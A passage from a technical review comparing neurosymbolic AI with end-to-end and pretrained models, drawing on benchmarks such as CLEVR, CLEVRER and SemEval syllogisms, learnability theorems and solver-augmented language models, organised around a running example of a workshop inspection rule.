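| Concept Learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
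| MAC with object outlines | 98.7% | 68.4% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |
| TbD with object outlines | 99.0% | 55.0% |

The outlines hardly helped, so access to an object detector alone does not explain the Concept Learner's advantage. Still, the 10% figure leaves out some of what went into the system. The detector was trained on 4,000 further CLEVR images with a box drawn around every object, and the part that recognises colours and shapes started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without ImageNet, accuracy on the questions fell by only 0.5 points. Mao and colleagues also presented the questions in order of difficulty, which they call essential.

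CLEVR suits this method because its makers generated the questions from programs. On real photographs with questions written by people, the Concept Learner was only about as accurate as MAC and a simpler network.

Advocates still rely on these results. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) presents the Concept Learner's tests again, and Chiatti and colleagues cite DeepProbLog as one of three works supporting their claim about data efficiency. Yet the Dagstuhl participants themselves concluded that tasks like MNIST addition do not capture real-world complexity. Thanapalasingam and colleagues also report that one working group warned against benchmarks that make neurosymbolic systems look better than they are. Neither early experiment involved rules about time. Umili and colleagues later tested such rules on image sequences.

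### Longer sequences and new combinations

The guarantee for 234 traces covers only new traces of the same kind as those in training. A correct rule doesn't have this limit. The workshop's automaton, for example, works the same way after 2,000 clips as after 20.

Sorting provides the clearest evidence for building in known rules. Manhaeve and colleagues gave DeepProbLog a sorting program with one gap, the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers, and trained a small neural network to fill it. After training on lists of two numbers, the system sorted lists of 64 without error. An earlier system, differentiable Forth, had the same program and did equally well after training on lists of two or three. After training on lists of four, however, its accuracy on lists of 64 was only 20.65%, even though the program was correct, because the program's long runs caused computational problems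 during training.

The inputs in that test were numbers, so the systems could not misread them, but perception errors add up over a long recording. If a module names each clip correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every clip right in 82% of 20-clip recordings but in only 13% of 200-clip recordings. The model's accuracy may therefore fall on longer recordings, even though the rule stays valid at any length.

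The Concept Learner handled unfamiliar combinations well. Mao and colleagues trained it on scenes with fewer than six objects and on questions that needed only short programs. It reached 98.8% accuracy on scenes and questions of every size, compared with 91.9% for TbD. The part that translates questions had already been trained on the full dataset, so the result shows how well the model ran longer programs on larger scenes, not how well it understood longer questions.

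In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus points to a similar result with robots. A system with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of attempts at a three-block puzzle, while the best network trained to turn images and instructions directly into movements succeeded in 34%. The planner-based system also solved 78% of attempts at a four-block version it had never seen, which the networks could not solve. In June 2026 Marcus predicted a far more data-efficient successor to language models, but results on block puzzles are weak evidence for such a broad forecast.

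### When labels on answers are enough

The argument about cheap labels holds only if the answers contain enough information to identify the symbols. He and Li (2025) worked out when this is the case in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. They assume that the perception module already sorts inputs into the right groups, so that all images of a 3 are together, and only has to learn which name belongs to which group. Training can then find the correct names if exactly one way of naming the groups fits every possible label. If several ways fit, no amount of extra data will show which one is correct.

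Addition passes this test. Addition modulo 9, where only the remainder after division by 9 counts, fails because swapping 0 and 9 never changes an answer. The workshop's rule also fails because it treats cutting and welding alike. He and Li prove that, with unlimited data, the average share of wrong symbols is at most d/L, where L is the number of symbols and d is the number whose names the rule doesn't determine. For the workshop, this limit is 2/4, or 50%.

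Adding rules can remove the ambiguity. He and Li trained one network on sums modulo 3 and sums modulo 4. Neither task alone can identify any digit, but together they determine the sum modulo 12, which is enough to identify all ten. With sums modulo 2 and modulo 3, eight digits still could not be identified. In the workshop, a second rule, forbidding welding before cutting, would distinguish those two activities if the supervisor marked each rule separately. A single mark for both rules would create a new ambiguity, because the names for cutting and inspecting could be swapped if those for welding and packaging were swapped too.

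When only one naming fits, He and Li show that the share of wrong symbols is at most ε once the number of examples exceeds

N = (1/κ) × ln(|B|/ε)

Here |B| is the number of possible symbol sequences and κ is the probability of the rarest one. For pairs of digits, |B| is 100 and κ is 1/100 if all pairs are equally common, so about 760 labelled pairs suffice for an error of 5%, which is a realistic number. But the formula is based on having enough examples for every possible sequence to appear at least once. Twenty clips with four activities can form about 1.1 trillion sequences, which would require at least 34 trillion examples, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for long recordings.

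He and Li prove that, without the assumption about groups, a sufficiently flexible network can fit all the answers and still get symbols wrong whenever some answer has more than one explanation. They suggest obtaining the groups through pretraining, in which case some of the reduction in labels depends on data from elsewhere.

*On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023) gives guarantees under a different condition, which is that each symbol, when repeated to fill the whole input, must produce an answer that no other repeated symbol produces. Adding digits meets this condition. For example, two 3s make 6, and no other pair of equal digits does. A yes-or-no verdict has only two values, so it can meet the condition for at most two symbols, and the workshop has four.

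### Labels on every step

A supervisor could avoid these problems by labelling every step, and theory also shows how that extra work can help. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that repeatedly reads a string and adds one symbol to it. After T steps, the last symbol is the model's answer. The learner must learn the rule for choosing each symbol from examples that show either the whole chain or only the answer.

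In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved that if the learner sees the whole chain, the number of examples needed does not depend on T, the number of steps, whenever the set of possible step rules has finite VC dimension. VC dimension is a standard measure of how many different patterns of outputs a set of rules can produce. If the learner sees only the final answers, the number of examples can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the set of rules.

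In the worst case, giving each example one label instead of one per step saves no labelling. A 20-step task could need about 20 times as many examples, which means the same number of labels in total and 20 times as many recordings. The best case is also common in this field. If the learner has a fixed, finite list of candidate rules, the number of examples it needs has a limit that does not depend on length, as with the 5,832 automata. A known rule shortens that list to one. The learner must still learn to recognise symbols in images, which the theorems do not cover because the model they describe takes only symbols as input.

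### Rules that people can change

Manhaeve and colleagues complain that subject experts can neither understand nor modify a deep network. Such experts can understand and modify a written rule. If the workshop decides that every packaging step needs its own inspection, a developer only has to redirect one transition of the automaton, so that packaging leads from "cleared" back to "waiting". The perception module does not change, whereas an end-to-end network would need recordings labelled under the new rule.

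This works only if the module has learned the right names. If it has swapped cutting and welding, the mistake shows up only when someone adds a rule that treats the two differently. An edit can therefore require new symbol labels.

Chiatti and colleagues concede that purely symbolic representations often require people to specify everything by hand, and that they can make learning less efficient because gradients do not pass through them.

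## The case for learning the structure from data

Researchers have often built human knowledge into AI systems, only for simpler systems to overtake them. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have proved the most effective "by a large margin". He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. If researchers treat the available computing power as fixed, they have few ways to improve a system other than adding human knowledge. But within a few years much more computing power becomes available, and the methods that can use it pull ahead.

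One of Sutton's examples is the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. But its programmers had written in the rules of chess, so it did not have to discover how a bishop moves. The workshop's rule about inspection is more like the rules of chess than like advice on playing well. Sutton's argument is therefore stronger against hand-built guesses about how something works than against rules that people have laid down themselves.

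People who prefer to learn the structure from data also object that symbols discard information. If the perception module outputs "inspecting", the program cannot distinguish a careful inspection from a glance. When the correct verdict depends on that difference, no rule about the workshop's four symbols can recover the difference. An end-to-end network can use anything in the video that helps to predict the label.

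Written rules also tend to be incomplete. Suppose the workshop lets workers package scrap without inspecting it, but the manual omits this exception. The supervisor will mark some recordings "yes" that the automaton rejects. Training then pushes the perception module to misclassify the packaging in those recordings, so a gap in the rule can damage the grounding as well as the verdicts.

Finally, pretraining supplies more knowledge than anyone could write down as rules. A vision-language model may already have learned what a welding torch looks like, that welding produces sparks, and that a sealed box has probably been packaged.

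### CLEVRER and the model built for it

The best-documented case of a general network overtaking neurosymbolic models involves short videos of colliding objects. Yi, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *CLEVRER*, used a physics engine to generate 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders moving across a tabletop. They also generated about 305,000 questions of four types:

- Descriptive questions ask what happened, such as how many metal objects are moving at the end.
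- Explanatory questions ask which objects or events were responsible for a collision.
- Predictive questions ask what will happen after the video ends.
- Counterfactual questions ask what would happen if, for example, the grey object were removed.

All but the descriptive questions are multiple choice, and a model must judge every option correctly to get the question right. Random guessing therefore answers only about 10% of counterfactual questions correctly.

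Yi and colleagues built NS-DR, a neurosymbolic model that answers questions about videos. Suppose the question is whether the cube would hit the red object if the grey object were removed. One network detects the objects in each frame and labels their colour, material and shape. Another translates the question into a program. A third, which has learned how objects move and collide, simulates the scene without the grey object. Hand-written Python functions then run the program on the simulated events. They look for collisions between the cube and the red object, and return "yes" if there are any.

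The object detector learned from 4,000 frames with every object outlined and described, and the translator learned from 1,000 questions paired with their programs. These annotations were easy to produce because the computer that generated the videos already had the information. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that such annotations would be hard to obtain in real applications.

### A general network overtakes it

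Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, replaced the simulator and the program with a single network called Aloe. It samples 25 frames from a video. A separate network, trained without labels, divides each frame into up to eight objects and describes each object with 16 numbers. These descriptions and the words of the question go into a transformer, a network in which every element can draw on information from every other. The transformer returns the answer.

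Aloe also learns from unlabelled video. During training, Ding and colleagues hid one object's description in each frame and had the transformer reconstruct it from the rest. This rewards the network for learning how objects move.

The table compares Aloe with NS-DR, MAC and DCL. MAC is the attention network from the Concept Learner's tests, here with added information about the objects. DCL, from *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (2021), is a neurosymbolic successor to NS-DR that needs the programs but no object labels.

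| Question type | MAC | NS-DR | DCL | Aloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 86.4% | 88.1% | 90.7% | 94.0% |
| Explanatory | 22.3% | 79.6% | 82.8% | 96.0% |
| Predictive | 42.9% | 68.7% | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Counterfactual | 25.1% | 42.2% | 46.5% | 75.6% |

Aloe also transferred to other tasks with little effort, whereas Ding and colleagues point out that using NS-DR on a different task can mean rewriting its entire symbolic part. On ACRE, where a model must work out which objects make a machine light up, Aloe reached about 94% accuracy with settings carried over from another task, compared with 67% for the best neurosymbolic model. It did worse than that model on questions that required combining indirect evidence (71% against 88%).

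They also report that Aloe nearly matched the previous best results with 50–60% of the labelled data. With half the labels, it answered 37% of counterfactual questions correctly when it was also trained to reconstruct hidden objects, and 13% when it wasn't. The reconstruction task used all the training videos, including those whose questions had been left out.

This is weaker evidence of data efficiency than it may seem. Half of CLEVRER's videos are for training, so 50–60% of the labels is roughly 75,000 to 90,000 answered questions. NS-DR's detector and translator together needed 5,000 annotations, although each annotation took more information to produce than an answer does. The two systems' labels are too different for a single percentage to show which system needed less labeling.

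CLEVR, the earlier test on still images, gives a clearer comparison. *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (2017) used a general network and reported the best results on CLEVR at the time. The neurosymbolic Concept Learner later did only slightly better than general networks with all the training images, but much better with only a tenth of them.

### Why NS-DR lost

Aloe has less built-in structure than NS-DR, but it still divides the scene into objects. When Ding and colleagues replaced its object descriptions with ordinary image features, counterfactual accuracy fell from 75.6% to 32.4%, below NS-DR's score. Aloe's accuracy therefore depended on dividing the scene into objects, but did not require hand-written collision logic.

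NS-DR's logic was probably not its main problem either. Yi and colleagues attribute its low counterfactual score to the learned simulator, whose predictions become less accurate over longer periods. An analysis by Ding and colleagues suggests that these errors lowered the score substantially. In about 47% of counterfactual questions, the removed object never hit anything, so removing it changes nothing. Of the remaining questions, about 45% have the same answer whether or not the object is removed. A program that identified every event in the video correctly but ignored the removal would therefore get about 71% of counterfactual questions right, far more than NS-DR did with its simulation.

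That also makes Aloe's 75.6% less impressive. On the difficult questions, where ignoring the removal gives a wrong answer, Aloe scored 59.8%. This is well above chance, so it had learned something about what removing an object does.

CLEVRER is a poor guide to rules like the workshop's, because an automaton can apply such a rule exactly without simulating anything. Its videos are also unusually clean. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) counts this as an advantage, since trouble recognising objects is then less likely to obscure how well a model reasons. But it also means that CLEVRER cannot show how well either design performs in a cluttered workshop.

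### CLEVRER with pretrained models

By 2026, a pretrained model could compete with NS-DR without any training on the task. *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models on 1,000 CLEVRER videos, leaving out the descriptive questions. It also introduced ATW, a system in which Gemini 3 Flash builds a simulation of the scene and runs experiments in it.

| Question type | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.5 | ATW |
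|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | 50.3% | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| Predictive | 42.7% | 85.7% | 88.6% |
| Counterfactual | 16.6% | 51.3% | 75.2% |

GPT-5.5 saw only eight frames of each video, yet it scored higher than NS-DR on predictive and counterfactual questions and slightly lower on explanatory ones. This supports the argument that pretraining can replace hand-built knowledge, although CLEVRER has been public since 2019 and may have been in the model's training data. Aloe, a network with about 15 million weights trained specifically for CLEVRER, scored higher than GPT-5.5 on all three types of question.

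In a smaller test on 100 videos, Zeng and colleagues gave the weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, the positions and movements of the objects. It answered 9.7% of counterfactual questions correctly without a simulator and 70.8% when it could also build and run one simulation. The simulator's physics is hand-built, so this result favours combining learned and built-in knowledge over relying on learning alone.

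### Sequences generated by rules

Other benchmarks test how well neural networks learn rules about order. *SYMSeqBench* (Zajzon, Bouhadjar and colleagues, 2026) generates sequences from automata and can turn each symbol into a recording of a spoken word. The same word can occur in several states of the automaton, just as an inspection could come before packaging or after a repair. The network must therefore use earlier words in the sequence to identify the current state.

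The table shows accuracy for three kinds of network. The GRU is a recurrent network, and Mamba is a newer design that also carries a running summary from step to step. The number of possible sequences grows faster with length in the complex automaton.

| Automaton | Transformer | GRU | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 86.6% | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| More complex | 45.1% | 46.3% | 60.6% |

Accuracy fell sharply on the complex automaton, even though the networks used for it had 14 to 37 times as many weights. Because the input is speech, some errors may come from misrecognizing a word rather than from tracking the state incorrectly.

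*ROTE* (Chen, Güttel and Mozaffari, 2026) removed that uncertainty by giving networks the symbols directly. Each sequence repeats one random pattern until it is 3,500 symbols long. A network learns to predict the next symbol from the previous 100, then continues the sequence for 100 symbols using its own predictions. The hardest patterns had a median length of 174 symbols, so they occurred about 20 times before the final 100 symbols, and the networks trained on only part of that material.

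Across 640 trained models, the GRU continued the sequence without error in 92.5% of runs, compared with 61.3% for a standard transformer. Small error rates add up over 100 steps, as perception errors do in a long recording. Here one mistake also makes later ones more likely, because the wrong symbol becomes part of the input.

This gap is weak evidence about what transformers can learn. When Chen and colleagues gave six designs about the same number of weights and tested them on hard patterns, the transformer succeeded in seven of eight runs. Performer, a transformer variant that had come last in the main comparison, succeeded in all eight. The main result therefore depends heavily on size and training settings. The researchers also point out that a network can continue a familiar pattern without discovering an unknown rule.

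Recovering a rule exactly can be impossible without examples of violations. Zajzon and colleagues cite a theorem by E. Mark Gold that implies no method can identify every automaton from permitted sequences alone. In the workshop, recordings of workers who always followed the rule would also fit a rule that allows everything. The supervisor's "no" marks help, but finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of marked sequences is still NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. A neural network can avoid this search because it only has to predict well.

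### The reply from advocates of built-in rules

Advocates of neurosymbolic models reply that pretraining only moves the need for data elsewhere, which is a fair objection to calling GPT-5.5 data-efficient without qualification. But the developer pretrains a model once and many users benefit, while each new domain needs its own rules. The objection also applies to neurosymbolic models with pretrained parts, including the Concept Learner, but not to Aloe, which used no data from outside CLEVRER.

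They also reply that correct answers do not show which rule a network follows. For example, CLEVRER's counterfactual questions ask what would happen if an object were removed, but a model could get most of them right while ignoring the removal. Ding and colleagues concede that Aloe's attention weights are harder to interpret than the explicit steps of a neurosymbolic model.

A network's own explanation is not enough to show how it reached its answer. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small vision-language models to write out their reasoning and mark the part of the video that supported each step. They then blacked out the marked areas and counted how many correct answers became wrong. For comparison, they blacked out areas of the same size elsewhere in the same frames.

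| Videos | Marked areas hidden | Other areas hidden |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| NExT-QA (real videos) | 2.3% | 2.1% |

On the real videos, the marked areas usually showed the right objects but mattered little more than random areas, partly because the objects remained visible in other frames. When the researchers hid the named objects throughout the video, 10.2% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.5% when they hid other areas. The models did use the objects, but a reader could not have told from the marked frames alone what an answer depended on.

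Training on written explanations also lowered accuracy. A model trained on explanations for both sets of videos judged 73.9% of CLEVRER's answers and options correctly, while one trained on the same questions without explanations reached 90.6%. In a neurosymbolic model such as NS-DR, the answer depends on the symbols by design, because the program has no other access to the video, but this does not guarantee that the symbols are correct.

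## The case for adding symbolic programs to a pretrained model

A vision-language model can often recognise activities without examples from the workshop, so a user can check the inspection rule without training a model. They prompt the model to classify each clip as one of the four activities, arrange the labels into a trace and run the automaton on it. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) call this neurosymbolic prompting in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. They argue that it keeps the reliable program and readable symbols of a neurosymbolic model without the drawbacks of training one from scratch.

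Skipping training also makes the program simpler. NeSyA and DeepDFA have to express a rule as additions and multiplications so that the training signal can pass back through it, but a prompted system can use an ordinary Python function. The model usually gives one name per clip, such as "packaging", instead of a probability for each activity. A reader with the trace and the rule can therefore work out the verdict exactly, which was not possible in the earlier example with three clips at 70% welding. But the program can no longer distinguish a confident answer from a guess. *NePTune* (2025) keeps this information by taking a score for each concept from the vision-language model. It combines the scores with differentiable operations, so a developer can start without training and fine-tune the system later.

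When the input is text, it often includes the rules needed to solve the problem. The pretrained model translates the sentences into logical formulas, and a solver (a program that works out what follows from them) computes the answer. Nobody has to write rules by hand for each new domain, which removes one of the main objections to building rules into a system.

### Prompting compared with training

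Stein and colleagues compared prompting with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train their perception modules on labelled final answers, as DeepProbLog does. They used five tasks:

- Sum5: add five handwritten digits.
- HWF5: work out a handwritten expression with three digits and two operators.
- Leaf: name a plant from a photograph of one leaf. The neural part supplies the leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a decision tree from a plant database turns these into a species.
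- CLUTRR: read a short story about a family and work out how two of its members are related.
- CLEVR: answer questions about the computer-generated scenes that Mao and colleagues used for the Concept Learner.

The prompts contained 2 to 17 examples per task with the correct symbols. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers. Its middle columns cover the Qwen2.5-VL family of models, from 3 to 72 billion weights.

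| Task | Best trained system | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 72B | Best prompted model | Lead of training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | 97.5% (Scallop) | 7.5% | 59.5% | 79.0% | 86.0% (GPT-4o) | +11.5 |
| HWF5 | 96.6% (Scallop) | 1.5% | 3.0% | 25.0% | 71.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | +25.6 |
| Leaf | 82.3% (ISED) | 21.5% | 33.5% | 39.0% | 50.9% (GPT-4o) | +31.4 |
| CLUTRR | 40.0% (Scallop) | 56.0% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% (Qwen 72B) | −39.0 |
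| CLEVR | 75.0% (Scallop) | 25.0% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% (Qwen 72B) | −15.0 |

Accuracy rises with size in every row, and Stein and colleagues conclude that training a specialised module helps less and less as pretrained models grow. The trend is less regular outside the Qwen family. InternVL2.5 solved 14% of the HWF5 expressions with 38 billion weights and none with 78 billion, and the larger of two Llama models did worse than the smaller one on Leaf. Training did not always work either, since ISED solved only 2.3% of the HWF5 expressions.

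Small differences in how accurately models read each symbol become larger on tasks with several symbols. If misreadings are independent and rarely cancel out, GPT-4o's 86% on Sum5 corresponds to reading about 97% of single digits correctly, compared with 99.5% for Scallop. Stronger models have long since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the table shows how much training helped as of early 2025.

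Stein and colleagues also added 3% Gaussian noise, a faint random speckle, to the images. On the two tasks they give figures for, the trained systems lost 21 and 11 percentage points, while the prompted ones lost 6 on each. On Sum5, Scallop fell below both Gemini and the 7-billion-weight Qwen model as the noise increased, although people could still read the digits.

They take this as a sign that training overfits to the peculiarities of a dataset. In one example, the last of five digits looks more like a 1 than a 2. Gemini reads it as a 1, while Scallop gives the recorded answer, 2. They suggest that Scallop may have memorised the image. It may also have learned how the people who wrote these digits form a 2, which is useful as long as new digits come from the same people. Similarly, a model used in a workshop with one fixed camera could benefit from learning the peculiarities of that camera's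 images, but only until someone replaces the camera.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Better perception explains only part of the trained systems' advantage. Stein and colleagues checked Scallop's symbols on the problems that Scallop answered correctly and prompted Gemini did not. The symbols were correct in 0% of these cases on CLUTRR, 16% on Leaf and 14% on CLEVR. They use the term "symbol hallucination" for cases where the perception module outputs symbols that do not appear in the input but lead the program to the recorded answer. The term covers both reasoning shortcuts and cases in which a faulty program can reach that answer only from wrong symbols.

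An earlier paper by the same group, *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2025), describes a faulty program. In a CLUTRR story, Benjamin is Timothy's uncle, Timothy is William's father and William is Connie's father, and the task is to work out how Benjamin is related to Connie. Gemini extracted every relation correctly, but the program could not derive such a distant relation and returned "unknown". Scallop's module misread Benjamin as Timothy's son, which would make him William's brother and therefore Connie's "uncle", the recorded answer.

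The Leaf dataset does not label the margin, shape or texture of its leaves, so Stein and colleagues hired ten people to judge them. Each person answered 45 questions, 15 per feature, about whether Scallop's symbol was correct for photographs on which Scallop and Gemini disagreed. The table includes Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between the judges, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

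| Measure | Margin | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments that Scallop was wrong | 58.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Agreement between judges (kappa) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The judges agreed on texture barely more often than chance. Many of the photographs apparently don't show the features clearly enough to identify. A module that still arrives at the right species must have learned something else, perhaps the overall look of a lemon leaf, and then output whichever features lead the decision tree to "lemon".

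Scallop's concept accuracy figures of 0%, 16% and 14% come only from problems that Gemini got wrong, so they don't measure its overall accuracy. A problem is more likely to be in that group if the program gives a wrong answer from correct symbols, as in the story about Benjamin. Stein and colleagues give no such figures for Sum5 and HWF5. The program for those tasks is plain arithmetic, so Scallop probably leads there because it reads the symbols better.

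### More objects than in training

Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, tested whether a pretrained model learns a rule when fine-tuned on labelled answers. They used the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-VL on three tasks: adding two handwritten numbers, saying whether a row of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s (a rule that a two-state automaton can check), and saying whether all objects of the same shape also had the same colour.

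The fine-tuning images contained three digits or objects, and the test images up to seven. Chen and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with VLC, a system that prompts the same model for the symbols and passes them to a circuit compiled from the rule. In another version of VLC, they fine-tuned the model to name the symbols in the three-object images.

| Task | Objects | Model alone | Fine-tuned on answers | VLC | VLC, fine-tuned on symbols |
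|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 27% | 80% | 55% | 86% |
| Addition | 7 | 2% | 1% | 52% | 53% |
| Odd number of 1s | 3 | 72% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Odd number of 1s | 7 | 50% | 52% | 60% | 84% |
| Same shape, same colour | 3 | 65% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Same shape, same colour | 7 | 67% | 58% | 92% | 97% |

A model fine-tuned on answers was nearly perfect on three binary digits but no better than chance on seven. Fine-tuning on symbols generalized much better on two of the tasks. A larger model would not necessarily have closed the gap. Chen and colleagues tested larger versions without a program, and accuracy on rows of five binary digits stayed near 50%.

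They also tested ViperGPT, in which a language model writes the program and the program calls other pretrained models to examine the image. With seven objects, it answered 85% of the colour questions correctly but almost none of the additions. Its programs were correct, and Chen and colleagues trace the failure to an object detector that could not find the digits.

VLC also reached right answers from wrong symbols, although it gets its symbols by prompting and so had no training that could have encouraged this. With seven coloured shapes, its label accuracy was 92%, but its concept accuracy was 62%. Concept accuracy apparently requires every object in an image to be right, whereas the answer can survive a mistake. For example, calling a green triangle blue does not change the answer if the image contains no other triangle.

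### When the model can reason by itself

Many newer language models can solve short logic problems without a solver. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-Reasoner on problems from three benchmarks. Each model answered both by chain of thought (reasoning step by step in ordinary language) and by translating the problem into logic for a solver.

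The solver changed average accuracy across the benchmarks by −0.25 to +0.63 percentage points, depending on the model. Earlier studies with GPT-4 and GPT-4o had reported gains of 5 to 19 points on two of the same benchmarks. Those gains were larger partly because the studies let the systems revise or vote on their translations. In the new test, all four models scored above 96% without a solver, so a solver could add little.

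The solver helped more on longer problems. Wang and colleagues generated new problems that needed up to 17 inference steps. The solver and chain of thought both stayed above 90% up to five steps, but the solver's lead grew to 5 points at six to nine steps, 8 points at 10 to 13 and 14 points at 14 to 17. Chain of thought failed mostly because of wrong inferences. The solver made none, but the translations became less reliable as the texts got longer. For instance, a model sometimes defined the same property inconsistently.

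This test may understate the solver's advantage. Wang and colleagues tried to remove faulty problems by discarding every one on which a language model's direct answer differed from the solver's, which probably also removed some that are hard for chain of thought. They also left out rules about time, so the results do not show how well these models handle temporal logics such as LTLf. More capable models have appeared since, so a solver may now start to help only on problems that take more than six steps.

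A small model has more to gain. One task at SemEval-2026, a yearly competition in language technology, was to judge whether syllogisms are valid regardless of how plausible they sound. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, entered a system that joins a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to Prover9, a theorem prover. One of the problems runs, in simpler words: no computer is a tablet, all tablets are electronic devices, so some electronic devices are not computers. With ∀ for "for every", ∃ for "there is" and → for "implies", the correct translation is

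- ∀x (computer(x) → ¬tablet(x))
- ∀x (tablet(x) → device(x))
- ∃x (device(x) ∧ ¬computer(x))

Prover9 then tries to derive the last line from the other two. The proof also needs the assumption that tablets exist, which is standard in Aristotle's logic and which the system adds automatically. The system failed on this problem because the model wrote "noncomputer(x)" instead of "¬computer(x)". Prover9 treats "noncomputer" as a property unrelated to "computer", so it could not derive the conclusion, even though the conclusion does follow.

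Such mistakes were rare. Kartáč and colleagues compared several set-ups on 500 syllogisms. The table includes the "content effect", the average gap in accuracy between groups of syllogisms that differ in plausibility or validity.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Model translates, Prover9 decides | 95.8% | 2.3 |
| Model translates, model decides | 79.2% | 20.2 |
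| Model translates straight into Prover9's notation | 86.0% | 12.2 |

Even an unbiased system has a content effect above zero, because chance makes it a little more accurate on some groups than on others. Kartáč and colleagues show that the expected value is about

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

where a is the accuracy as a fraction and N is the number of syllogisms in each of four groups. With 125 per group, this gives 2.0 points for the system with Prover9 and 3.7 for the model alone. The prover therefore brought the effect down to roughly the level of chance, while the model alone was clearly swayed by content. On the official test, the system scored 95.3% and came 19th of 35, so it was far from the best entry.

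Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025), in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, got a less favourable result with the same prover. They tested five models with 7 to 32 billion weights on stories with about five premises each. Chain of thought answered 56–77% of the problems correctly, while translation combined with the prover answered 53–68% correctly. They also used a smaller set of problems in which other researchers had replaced key nouns with implausible ones. The replacement changed the prover's accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, whereas one model's accuracy with chain of thought fell from 93% to 73%. Chain of thought was still more accurate than the prover for all five models after the replacement.

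Notation may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Kartáč and colleagues had their model write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language common in training data, and converted them with fixed rules. Their system scored 10 points lower when it wrote directly in Prover9's notation, as the models in the other study did. Bansal and colleagues reduced this effect by taking a majority vote over ten translations and ignoring any that Prover9 could not read, so their longer and more varied stories probably contributed to the difference too.

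### Programs inside and outside the network

In the 2025 review *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI*, Lappin asks whether the location of the symbolic part matters. He calls a model "injective" if its designers put symbols or rules into the network's internal processing or its training data. In a "federative" model, the network and the reasoning program work separately and communicate through an interface, as in neurosymbolic prompting.

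Lappin finds little benefit from injection. Adding grammatical trees to BERT, an early transformer for language, raised accuracy by only 1–2% in most cases, and such gains tend to shrink as the plain network gets more training data. He considers the federative results more promising. In one study, GPT-4o did much better on problems such as planning the shortest round trip when it passed them to an optimisation program. But the same arrangement did not work well with Llama 3.1, and Lappin calls the advantage of federative models "still a conjecture".

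His evidence doesn't settle whether training through a rule is worthwhile. Most of the injective models he covers contain grammar or hand-made features, and none contains an automaton. NeSyA fits neither category well, because its rule stays separate from the network but shapes what the network learns. Some of the gains are larger than they look. In a model that outlines aneurysms in brain images, hand-made features raised the overlap with the correct outline from 0.916 to 0.968, removing about 60% of the remaining error.

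### What counts as neurosymbolic

Stein and colleagues count commercial chatbots that write and run code as tools for neurosymbolic prompting. If they are right, much of the AI industry has adopted the approach. Supporters of learning from data can cite the same chatbots as evidence for their view, because the models learned to write code from examples rather than from rules. They can also point to the shrinking benefit of solvers on short problems, which fits Sutton's argument that general methods catch up with hand-built structure.

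A language model can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

| Arrangement | Source of the rules | What produces the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted symbols and a hand-written program | A person | The program |
| Translation for a solver | The text of the problem, as the model translates it | The solver |
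| Code that the model writes and runs | The model | The code |
| A proof checked in Lean | The logic built into Lean | The model, while Lean accepts or rejects its proof |

The first two arrangements are neurosymbolic in the sense that a network supplies symbols and explicit rules compute the answer. Code written by the model meets this definition only when the model also turns the input into symbols for the code to process. With Lean, the network finds the proof and the symbolic part checks it. The check makes the proof trustworthy, but this arrangement is weak evidence that a network needs built-in rules to find one.

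Researchers also use the label "neurosymbolic" for work in which no program runs. In *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) paired 1,000 logic problems with programs for a reasoning system called NARS. The model they released, which they trained on this data, outputs only "true", "false" or "uncertain", so it is an end-to-end network.

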